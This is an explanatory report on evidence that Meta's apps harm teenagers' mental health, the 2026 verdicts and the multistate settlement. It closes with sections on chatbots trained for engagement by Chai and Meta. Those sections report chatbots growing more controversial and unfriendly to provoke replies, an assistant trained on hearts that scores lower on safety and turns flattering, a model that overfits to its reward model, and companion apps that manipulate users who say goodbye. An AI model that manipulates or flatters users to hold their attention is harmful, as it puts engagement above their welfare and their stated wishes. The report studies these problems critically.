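Advertisers pressured YouTube and X over what appeared beside their ads, while courts and state governments have pressured Instagram over the health of teenagers. In August 2026, Instagram's owner, Meta, agreed to pay American states up to $17.1 billion. The states claimed that Meta's apps harm young people's mental health and that Meta knew it. The evidence for both claims is weaker than a payment of that size might suggest.

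### What Meta's researchers asked teenagers

In November 2019, researchers at Facebook (now Meta) shared slides with colleagues about Instagram users who were going through hard times. They wrote on one slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The Wall Street Journal reported on the slide in September 2021, and it became the best-known evidence against the company. Four months before that report, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, had told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small."

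The slide's claim covers far fewer girls than it seems to, because the survey asked about Instagram's role only if people said they had experienced a given problem in the past 30 days. Fewer than 150 teenage girls, spread across six countries, answered the questions about body image, according to *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, a copy of the slides that Facebook later released with its own comments. About a third of those girls said Instagram made the problem worse. Pratiti Raychoudhury, Facebook's head of research, wrote in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) that another 22 percent said it made the problem better and 45.5 percent said it made no difference.

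With 150 answers, the standard error on "a third" is about 4 percentage points. The girls weren't a random sample of those with body image problems, but even if they had been, the true share could be from about 25 to 40 percent. The share answering "worse" was about 10 points higher than the share answering "better", or 1.8 standard errors, so the difference could be due to chance.

The answers were also opinions about causes, since a girl can't compare her mood with the mood she would have had without Instagram. As Facebook noted on a second set of slides, its survey included only Instagram users, so it missed anyone who had quit because the app made her unhappy.

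Facebook's defense had the same weakness. Raychoudhury stressed that on 11 of 12 issues, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Among those who had felt lonely, 51 percent said Instagram made things better and 13 percent said it made things worse. Such answers can't prove that Instagram relieves loneliness, just as they can't prove that it damages body image.

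Other alarming findings also came from small numbers of teenagers. The claim that teenagers blame Instagram for rising anxiety and depression came from focus groups with 40 teenagers, whom researchers chose because they were struggling. The Journal also reported that 13 percent of British teenagers with suicidal thoughts, and 6 percent of American ones, traced those thoughts to Instagram. These teenagers made up about 1 percent of the roughly 2,600 surveyed, or around 26 people. But 1 percent of ten million teenage users would be 100,000, so a company with Instagram's reach had good reason to investigate further.

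In another internal study, 34 percent of teenage girls felt a lot of pressure or extreme pressure to look perfect on Instagram, compared with 23 percent of all users. The figures come from *Research on Instagram and teens summaries from the Facebook Files* by Fairplay, a group that campaigns for children's safety online. Many girls also felt bad about their appearance for reasons unrelated to the app, so Instagram can't have caused the whole difference.

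The slides show that staff had a specific warning about girls and body image. Meta needed an experiment to find out whether Instagram was the cause.

### The experiment Meta stopped

In 2020, Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study, code-named Project Mercury, to measure the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

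The public learned this in November 2025 from a court filing by lawyers for school districts, described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The lawyers allege that Meta called off further work and dismissed the findings internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One staff researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes. The lawyers also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

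Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotes. The method did have a weakness. Participants knew they had given up Facebook, and those who had read that it causes depression may have expected to feel better and therefore reported that they did. However, this problem affects nearly every deactivation experiment, including the one Meta helped academics run later that year. It justified designing a better study rather than ending the research.

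The filing presents one side's case, and the documents behind it were not public when the press reported it. Mercury's result concerns Facebook, so it is only indirect evidence about teenagers on Instagram. But independent researchers have since found effects in the same direction, which makes the result easier to believe.

### Facebook's arrival at colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other American colleges over the next two and a half years. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this spread as a natural experiment. They compared the change in students' answers to a national health survey at colleges that had just gained Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that didn't have it yet.

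Suppose the average depression score rises from 10.0 to 10.5 at colleges that get Facebook and from 10.0 to 10.2 at the others. The estimated effect of Facebook is then 0.3, the difference between the two increases. This estimate is correct only if scores in both groups would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

The researchers found that Facebook worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. A decline of that size would move a student from the middle of the distribution to about the 47th percentile. Students also became more likely to say that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The evidence suggested that unfavorable comparisons with other students caused the decline, and such comparisons also worried Instagram's researchers.

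A small average change can matter more for people already close to serious illness. If 10 percent of students were severely depressed and everyone's score worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, the share would rise to about 11.6 percent, or about 16 more students in every thousand.

But this early version of Facebook had no engagement ranking. Facebook had already reached nearly all these colleges when it introduced the News Feed in September 2006. Some of the best causal evidence that a social network harmed young people's mental health therefore comes mostly from a site where they looked up each other's profiles. Ranking may make social comparisons more frequent or more painful, but this study can't show that it does.

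### What happens when adults quit

Deactivation experiments have found improvements of a similar size. The largest early experiment, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), took place before the 2018 midterm elections. The researchers had 580 people leave Facebook for four weeks and compared them with 1,081 others, according to a summary in *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020). Those who left spent more time with friends and family and watched more television. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, and they still used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

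The deactivation experiment before the 2020 election also measured emotions. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, combined happiness, depression and anxiety into one index. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better than people who left it for one week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.041. Either difference would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

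The Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25. Results for one subgroup are more likely to be flukes than results for a whole sample, but Facebook's slides had singled out young women. An average of 0.04 could mean that everyone felt 0.04 better, which few people would notice, or that one person in ten improved by 0.4 and nobody else changed, in which case Instagram was seriously harming a minority.

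All these participants were adults. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026), the sociologist Chris Felton identifies three other ways these experiments do not match the claim that social media caused a decline in teenagers' mental health. The experiments test quitting after years of use rather than joining for the first time. They usually last only one to three weeks, and they change one person's use while her friends keep using social media as before.

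Felton illustrates the first difference with an imagined girl, Alice, who has learned from years on social media to compare herself constantly with other people. Three weeks away may do little to break the habit, so an experiment would miss much of the harm. The third difference also matters because social media can affect a teenager who never uses it. Her friends may make plans without her or become more anxious themselves, and she may see the same posts on their phones. The experiment on collective traps likewise found that TikTok and Instagram harm students who aren't on them.

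Felton acknowledges that his argument removes one objection to the theory without proving it. The college study partly tests the theory, because it measured what happened when whole campuses joined Facebook. It found an effect of 0.085 standard deviations, which is close to the effects of quitting alone, so early Facebook does not seem to have affected whole groups much more than individuals. But children who start on Instagram at 11 could respond differently from college students in 2005.

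Most of these experiments also took place in the United States and Western Europe. The *Deactivation Experiment* page from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics describes a planned global experiment that builds on pilots with 894 people in three countries.

Researchers have also begun to apply the design to AI tools. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers paid people to give them up. They recruited 625 participants, enough to reliably detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, which is five times the Facebook effect. They would probably have missed an effect as small as those found for social media.

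### Correlations and the argument over teenagers

Studies of teenagers have mostly compared heavy users with light users. The best-known, *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019), used surveys of 355,358 young people. Those who used more technology had slightly lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being.

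Explaining 0.4 percent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about −0.06 (the square root of 0.004 is 0.063). A teenager's phone use is therefore almost useless for predicting how happy she is. But the share of variation explained is a poor measure of how many people are harmed. Suppose an app lowered the well-being of 1 teenager in 50 by 0.4 standard deviations and didn't affect anyone else. It would explain about 0.3 percent of the variation, while harming 200,000 out of every ten million teenagers.

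Orben and Przybylski also combined social media with other technology, such as television, and girls with boys. Felton notes that critics of such averages think social media harms girls more than boys. The correlation could also overstate the harm, because unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones for comfort.

A committee of the US National Academies reviewed this research in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024). It concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescents' health at the population level, which does not mean that the apps are safe. The committee also described ways in which social media can hurt or help individual teenagers and called for better standards for the industry.

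That same year, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health since the early 2010s. Another psychologist, Candice Odgers, disagreed in a review for Nature, writing that researchers had looked for the large effects he described and found small, mixed or no associations, and that teenagers who already had problems seemed to use social media more or differently. She had already summed up decades of research on young people and media as "mostly null" in an interview that Michigan Public (2021) carried.

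Haidt and Rausch (2026) replied with a broader case in *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report. They drew on seven lines of evidence, including surveys, corporate documents and natural experiments, and concluded that the harm is large enough to change the health of whole populations. The evidence is uneven, because surveys of worried parents and leaked slides can reveal a problem but can't establish that social media caused a national trend.

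The World Happiness Report (2026) notes that young people have become much less happy in North America and Western Europe, but that elsewhere they haven't become less happy relative to adults, even though social media is equally common there. If social media is a major cause, something else must determine where it does damage. The report still considers heavy users to be at risk, especially in English-speaking countries and Western Europe.

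The dispute is partly about what counts as harm. Haidt and Rausch also describe direct harms that don't depend on whether social media explains any national trend. NYU Stern, where both work, lists several. In Meta's internal research, 13 percent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances within a week. Forty-five percent of American teenagers say social media hurts their sleep, and an estimated 10 percent of adolescents have problematic use.

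Haidt and Rausch have the stronger argument on direct harms, because a stranger's sexual messages to a 13-year-old are harmful regardless of their effect on average depression scores. Nobody has convincingly attributed the national decline to social media, so Odgers has the stronger argument there. The experiments suggest that the apps do a little harm on average and possibly much more to some young women. None of this isolates the effect of engagement ranking, and in the experiment on X, turning ranking on or off did not significantly change life satisfaction.

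Since December 10, 2025, Australian law has required platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts. The law is changing the habits of whole groups of friends, which the deactivation experiments couldn't do. Researchers could compare 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, or Australia with similar countries. But friends of both ages influence each other, and some children will get around the limit, so these comparisons may understate its effect. The law has been in force for less than a year, so nobody can know its long-term effects yet.

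### Revenue while the evidence accumulated

Meta's revenue almost tripled from 2019, the year of the slides, to the end of 2025. The figures below for years through 2024 come from the company's annual reports, and the last is from Newsday (2026).

| Year | Meta's revenue, in billions | What happened that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $70.7 | Staff share the body image slides |
| 2020 | $86.0 | Meta runs Project Mercury |
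| 2021 | $117.9 | The Wall Street Journal reports on the slides |
| 2022 | $116.6 | The study of Facebook at colleges appears |
| 2023 | $134.9 | New Mexico and a group of other states sue |
| 2024 | $164.5 | Meta introduces special accounts for teenagers |
| 2025 | $201 | Project Mercury becomes public |

Meta's revenue from 2020 through 2025 was about $820 billion. Bad publicity about teenagers didn't stop the business from growing, but these figures cover users of every age on all of Meta's apps, so they don't show that harming teenagers was profitable. In *Social media platforms generate billions of dollars in annual ad revenue from U.S. youth* (2023), Raffoul, Ward and colleagues estimated that Instagram earned about $4 billion in 2022 from Americans aged 13 to 17. That is only a few percent of Meta's revenue that year, although teenagers also have value to the company as future adult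 users.

### Two verdicts in March 2026

Juries in New Mexico and California ruled against Meta on consecutive days. On March 24, the New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about how safe its apps were for young people. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, or $375 million (ConsumerAffairs, *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*).

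The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. It awarded her $6 million and made Meta responsible for 70 percent of it. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes how her lawyers got around Section 230, a federal law that protects internet companies from liability for what users post. They blamed the design of the apps, including autoplay, constant notifications and infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so the feed never ends.

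The lawyers showed the jury a Meta document according to which, to win with teenagers, the company must "bring them in as tweens." According to another document, 11-year-olds were four times likelier to return to Instagram than to a rival app, although Meta's minimum age is 13. Mark Zuckerberg answered with the market argument, asking why people would "keep using the product" if they felt they weren't having a good experience. But people with self-control problems may keep using something they would be better off without, and 11-year-olds are particularly poor at judging when to stop.

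Meta and Google pointed to records of abuse at home and noted that Kaley's therapist had never listed social media as a factor. The jury had to decide only whether the apps were more likely than not a "substantial factor" in her illness, not whether they had created it. The verdict is not scientific proof of causation, because no jury can see how the same girl would have turned out without Instagram. The New Mexico verdict was about deception, not causation.

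The trial judge in Los Angeles refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta then appealed, and Google said YouTube would too, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*.

In the second phase of New Mexico's case, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on August 6 that Meta's apps were a public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covers things like polluted rivers and blocked roads. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026), he wrote that the apps' "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement," including in ways that harm teenagers. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, most of it for treatment, and to limit teenagers' monthly use and notifications for five years. Meta said it would appeal.

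Biedscheid had identified engagement as the cause of the nuisance, but he didn't order Meta to change its algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. He concluded that Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of speech prevented him from doing so, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). The appeals will help decide how far American courts can regulate a feed's design without regulating what it shows.

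### What Meta agreed to change

A larger trial began on August 18 in Oakland, California, where four states represented a group that had sued Meta in 2023. Eight days later, Meta settled with nearly every state without admitting wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement within hours, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). News reports often put the total at $18 billion because they include a separate agreement with Texas, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains. Florida refused to join, and New Mexico had already won its own case.

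The main limits apply by default to users under 18, and some of them tighten if Meta's rivals accept similar terms:

| Term | At first | If rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time limit | 2 hours across Instagram and Facebook combined | 1 hour on each app |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of these two limits | 5 years | 10 years |
| Payment to the states over ten years | About $12 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

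Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night block, neither of which applies to direct messages. Meta will also mute most notifications during school hours, hide like counts, block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and interrupt teenagers after every 15 minutes of continuous use. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years.

The agreement does less about ranking. Teenagers will be able to choose a feed that isn't personalized, and parents can require it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). But the personalized feed remains the default, and few users use ranking controls, so most teenagers will probably keep it. Instagram's earlier "Take a Break" feature, which encouraged teenagers to close the app, had very limited uptake, as the states' lawyers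 pointed out to Mosseri at the trial.

The time limit should have more effect because it works even if the teenager does nothing. It will mainly affect the heaviest users, who are also most at risk. But it won't change what a girl sees during her two hours, and Meta still earns more if she uses all of them. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, compared the limit to allowing children two hours of cigarettes a day.

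The settlement's protections for teenagers also depend on Meta knowing which users are under 18. Meta has a year to put in place a system that distinguishes children, teenagers and adults with a required level of accuracy. The public may never see how well it works because the states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, according to Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* also notes that the settlement does not restrict infinite scroll.

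### Why the limits tighten if rivals join

Meta agreed to pay more and restrict itself further when its competitors do the same. Meta (2026) explained that when teenagers reach a limit on one app, "they simply move to another."

A time limit does less for teenagers when only one company enforces it, and that company loses just as much advertising. Suppose a girl spends three hours a day on Instagram, and the new limit cuts that to two. If she spends 45 minutes of the third hour on TikTok, Instagram loses an hour of advertising, TikTok gains 45 minutes, and she has only 15 more minutes away from social media. If TikTok also enforced a limit, Instagram would lose the same hour, but not to a competitor, and the girl might spend the whole hour away from social media.

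Meta has an obvious interest in this argument, and the evidence for it is mixed. In the 2018 deactivation experiment, people who left Facebook also spent less time on other social media. But the participants were adults, and TikTok was still new in the United States. A teenager whose app closes in the middle of the evening may be more likely than those adults to open another one.

The clauses also give the states a reason to pursue Meta's rivals, because the states receive about $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations and payments. That would suit Meta, since its competitors would face the same restrictions. The tighter time limit may also affect Meta less than it seems. A teenager who uses Instagram and Facebook equally would still have two hours in total, although one who uses only Instagram would lose half her time.

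Meta said that some changes, such as blocking the filters, made sense regardless of what its rivals did. It presented only the costlier changes as dependent on what the rest of the industry did. This is fairly strong evidence that competition can discourage a company from limiting use, even when the company says publicly that the limit is good for its users.

### What the penalty costs

The full $17.1 billion is $1.71 billion a year, or about 0.85 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue. In *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), Katharina Kopp of the Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, calculates that the annual amount equals about ten days of Meta's profit. She argues that even if Meta removes like counts, it keeps the incentive that led it to create them, because it still sells young people's attention to advertisers.

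If Instagram still earns about $4 billion a year from American teenagers, the $1.71 billion payment would be more than 40 percent of that annual revenue. A penalty of this size could make a company reconsider how it treats teenagers, but it is far too small to make it reconsider selling users' attention to advertisers.

Meta's shares closed up about 1 percent on the day of the settlement, after rising as much as 4 percent. The company expected to record a legal expense of about $10 billion, but it was worth more than $1 trillion, so the rise added at least that much to its market value. Shares often move by 1 percent for no clear reason, but investors had probably feared a worse outcome, such as a jury verdict or an order to change the feed.

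The penalty also came late, in a settlement almost seven years after Meta's staff shared the body image slides. A girl who was 13 when they shared them was 19 or 20 by August 2026, too old for any of the new protections. Meta did introduce teen accounts in 2024, before any verdict but after the states had sued.

### The trial that ended before it opened

The next jury was due to hear two teenagers' case against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in Los Angeles in November 2026, but all four companies settled. Meta reached its last agreement on October 30, after jury selection had begun. Snap settled on November 2, two days before opening statements, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). As a result, the jury reached no verdict on Snapchat, and Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, didn't have to testify.

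Meta paid the two teenagers a combined $7 million, according to anonymous sources cited by Bloomberg, and about 9,800 similar cases are pending against the four companies (Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*). If Meta paid $3.5 million in each case, the total would be about $34 billion, twice its settlement with the states. The actual total will probably be much lower, since courts may dismiss many of the cases and some don't involve Meta. But the private lawsuits could matter more to Meta than the public ones.

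In October 2026, a New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case about user data privacy and how Facebook handles hate speech. Meta said it would appeal that ruling too, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*.

The states are still pursuing the rest of the industry. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, told Politico that the next targets were Roblox, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (Schatz, in *Connecticut AG*). In early November, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to pass stronger protections for minors (Aaro, 2026, in *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*). TikTok, YouTube and Snap had not yet settled with the states, so Meta's looser limits remained in force.

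## Chatbots tuned for engagement by Chai and Meta

Meta also runs chatbots on Instagram, and in March 2026 its researchers described in detail how they trained these bots for engagement. Chai Research, a much smaller company whose app offers artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, had published a similar account three years earlier. These two cases test the comparison between feeds and chatbots most directly, because both companies made engagement the goal and reported the results.

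A feed can only reorder what people have already posted, whereas a chatbot writes new replies for each user. To make those replies more engaging, a developer needs user signals (records of how people reacted to earlier replies) and a way to turn them into training data.

### How Chai turned conversations into labels

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues started with a small language model trained further on novels. They then built a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's replies. Developers usually train reward models on the judgments of paid annotators. Chai considered that slow and expensive, so it trained its own on its customers' behavior.

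In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. If a conversation contained five replies from the chatbot, the first four got a label of 1 and the last got a 0. A stricter version gave a 0 to the last two. The paper says the stricter version worked better but gives the size of the improvement as "X%", so it reads like an unfinished draft. Chai also tried labels based on star ratings and on whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply.

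The reward model learned to predict these labels. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies and showed only the one with the highest predicted score. This is a small-scale version of the engagement ranking in social media feeds, which choose among a few hundred posts.

Suppose a user writes that she had a bad day at work. In this invented example, "Get some sleep" has a 60 percent chance of getting an answer, "What happened?" has an 85 percent chance, and "Your boss is obviously jealous of you" has a 90 percent chance. She would see the third reply because it is the most likely to get an answer, although the first may be the best advice.

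Chai tested the method on its customers and reported that conversations became up to 70 percent longer. In a separate 30-day A/B test, it compared three kinds of label with a chatbot that had no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
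| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30 percent gain could mean that 13 users in 100 came back instead of 10. The label that did most to prolong conversations produced the smallest gain in retention, and avoiding replies that users rejected produced a larger one. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the first two rows is only suggestive, but it is consistent with Pinterest's finding that shallow browsing is a misleading sign that people will return.

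Even a company that cares only about its own growth therefore has a reason not to maximize conversation length. Chai measured conversation length, rejected replies, star ratings and retention, none of which shows whether the people who kept coming back were better off.

### Each signal produces a different chatbot

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) examined how the replies themselves changed, which Chai's paper didn't do. They used data from BlenderBot, an experimental chatbot that Meta had put online. They trained several models to predict different user signals, had the chatbot draft 20 replies to each message, and picked the reply with the highest score.

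When the researchers picked replies that users were likely to answer, the share of controversial replies rose from 17 to 24.5 percent, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9 to 12.5 percent. The chatbot also asked for information more often. Human judges liked these replies no better than the original ones. The researchers suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking people into writing one more message, much as Facebook's points for comments favored posts that started arguments.

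Another model predicted whether the user would write back joyfully and at some length. Choosing replies by that score halved the controversial share to 8.5 percent, cut the unfriendly share to 6 percent, and produced replies that the judges preferred. Judging by the percentages, the sample was probably about 200 replies for each method. If so, the fall in controversial replies is about 2.6 standard errors, while the rise from the other signal is about 1.9 and could more easily be chance.

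*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose assistant, on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about 1 reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers chose this signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's replies and makes the model more likely to produce the kinds that score well.

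The assistant had three reward models, one each for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Han and colleagues kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and compared three weights for hearts:

- At 0, the assistant served as the baseline.
- At 0.1, it received 9.7 percent more hearts in an A/B test.
- At 0.3, it received 28 percent more.

As the weight on hearts rose, the helpfulness score fell further, and both heart-trained versions scored lower on safety. The heart model gave low scores even to justified refusals, because people rarely give hearts when they are refused. The assistant's tone became more cheerful, and when the researchers gave hearts too much weight, it began closing with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the training rewarded affectionate goodbyes.

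### How Meta trained its characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's most thorough attempt to tune chatbots for engagement. The chatbots play characters that users create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed 15 versions, all based on its Llama 3.1 language model. It tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by the following spring.

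Each version began with a sample of real conversations. Meta filtered them for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates, and limited any one character to 3 percent of the sample. Annotators then read the conversations, or chatted with the characters, and chose the more engaging of two replies. They also marked needless refusals and rewrote weak replies.

Meta trained its main reward model on these choices. The model gives each reply a score, r, and the difference between two scores determines how likely an annotator is to prefer one to the other:

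P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the predicted chance that the annotator picks A is 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to fit these predictions to the annotators' choices as closely as possible. But engagingness is hard to judge. On conversations the annotators held themselves, the last reward model in the report picked the reply they preferred 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

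User signals had a smaller role. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or send written feedback. They used only two of these predictions, the probability of continuing and the probability of a thumbs-up, to help select training examples. For each sampled conversation, a model wrote several replies, and Meta kept the best one if its score was high enough. Meta trained the chatbot to imitate these replies, then used reinforcement learning with the annotators' preferences as the main reward.

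Meta kept the user signals out of that last step because it had found several ways in which they mislead:

- Users tend to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the signal favors long answers over useful questions.
- They often give it while saying goodbye, when flattery is common. Nie and colleagues connect this to the flattery problem that OpenAI had with ChatGPT.
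- The rate of positive reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and making images, so a model can score well by recognizing the kind of conversation without judging the reply.
- A user may be reacting to something earlier in the conversation.

This was a sensible precaution, but engagement was still the goal. Meta had asked its annotators which reply was more engaging, not which was better for the user. The annotators' preferences also correlated closely with the two user signals, so training on either would change the chatbot in similar ways.

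Reinforcement learning treated the conversation so far as fixed and rewarded only the next reply. Like a feed's ranking formula, it did not directly reward the slow changes in users' tastes that Stuart Russell warned about. Meta could still favor versions that caused such changes, but only if the changes raised engagement within its seven-day tests.

### Eight releases

In each test, Meta typically gave the new version to a random 10 percent of traffic and the current version to another 10 percent. It then compared the two groups on engagement breadth, which is the average share of days on which people used the characters, and engagement depth, which is the average amount of use (apparently in messages sent) among people who used them at all.

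Depth can rise just because light users leave. If three people send 2, 10 and 30 messages, the average is 14. If the first person quits, the average rises to 20, although nobody has sent more messages. Breadth would fall in that case, so the two measures are more informative together.

The table gives percentage changes with approximate 95 percent margins. The last column is the share of comparisons, based on conversations from the public, in which the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's.

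| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth | Reward model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 4.4 | 52.2% |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7 ± 1.0 | +1.4 ± 4.5 | 53.6% |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1 ± 1.2 | +3.8 ± 3.5 | 63.7% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5 ± 1.0 | +18.2 ± 2.5 | 66.5% |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.05 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 70.7% |
| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +19.4 ± 2.3 | 58.8% |
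| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 3.9 | 68.1% |
| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4 ± 0.5 | +5.0 ± 1.0 | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues report that 7 of the 8 releases showed gains, of up to 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. The largest gains in breadth and depth came from different releases. Each measure rose in seven releases, but both rose in only six, and in four of those both gains were statistically significant.

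The gains would still add up to about 21 percent more breadth and 74 percent more depth if each version was tested against the one before it and every gain lasted. That is a generous assumption, because the tests ran for only a week. When Facebook removed its quality scores, use was higher after a month but lower after two years, and a livelier chatbot could also lose its appeal.

Some of the improvement had little to do with psychological pressure. Letting users ask a character for pictures raised breadth by 1.7 percent. Having the chatbot send pictures unprompted, along with other changes, raised it by another 2.1 percent. Violations of character creators' instructions also fell, from 26.6 percent in version 2 to 5.8 percent in version 8. A user who creates a gruff character presumably wants it to stay gruff, so here greater engagement may well have coincided with a better product.

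### The failure of version 12

With version 12, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9 percent, even though the reward model scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7 percent of the time on conversations from the public. That rate was the highest Meta recorded.

Nie and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had overfitted to the reward model. A reward model is reliable only for replies like those annotators judged for its training data. When training pushes a chatbot toward unusual replies, its scores can keep rising after the replies stop improving. Meta had a warning of this, because the win rate on conversations from its internal testing was only 43.7 percent.

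Meta decided afterwards that win rates should stay below 65 percent and ideally near 60. Its own results only weakly support that rule. Versions 11 and 14 exceeded the limit, at 66.5 and 68.1 percent, yet were among the most successful releases. Disagreement between results on public and internal conversations looks like a better warning sign, since both versions also did well on the internal ones.

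Version 12 shows that a developer can detect a bad reward model by checking its scores against real behavior. Meta's training assumed that the scores would track engagement and that engagement would track benefit to the user. The A/B test showed that the first assumption had failed, but it could not test the second, because a version that harmed people while holding their attention would have counted as a success.

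### What Meta measured on safety and welfare

Meta applied the safety standards it had developed for Llama 3.1. Automatic classifiers checked new characters, users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and people reviewed uncertain cases. Before release, a new version also had to pass automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behavior.

The published results cover excessive caution more fully than harm. Nie and colleagues tracked needless refusals and preachy replies, and both became less common. In the appendix, needless refusals to the public fell from 48.8 percent in version 9 to 20.4 percent in version 15, but the main text gives a fall from over 20 percent to under 5 percent, so the exact size of the improvement is unclear. Fewer refusals are good for users if the refused requests were harmless, but the table of results for all 15 versions has no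 row for harmful replies.

The table has no row for user welfare either. Nie and colleagues describe the product as a place for entertainment, social connection and well-being, but the results don't report whether people felt less lonely, slept worse, or regretted the time they spent. This doesn't mean that the characters harmed anyone. A lonely person who talked to one for an extra half hour may have had a better evening, but Meta's seven-day tests didn't measure whether she did.

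### When users say goodbye

When a user says goodbye, a chatbot reply that keeps her in the conversation puts engagement ahead of her stated wish to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond to goodbyes. In the records they examined, from two chatbots and an earlier experiment, between 11.5 and 23.2 percent of conversations included a goodbye, and people were more likely to say it in longer conversations.

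The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations, 200 on each of six apps, and say goodbye after four exchanges. On five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative by the researchers' definition. The rate was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai and 13.5 percent on Chai. The sixth, Flourish, a mental health app that operates as a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

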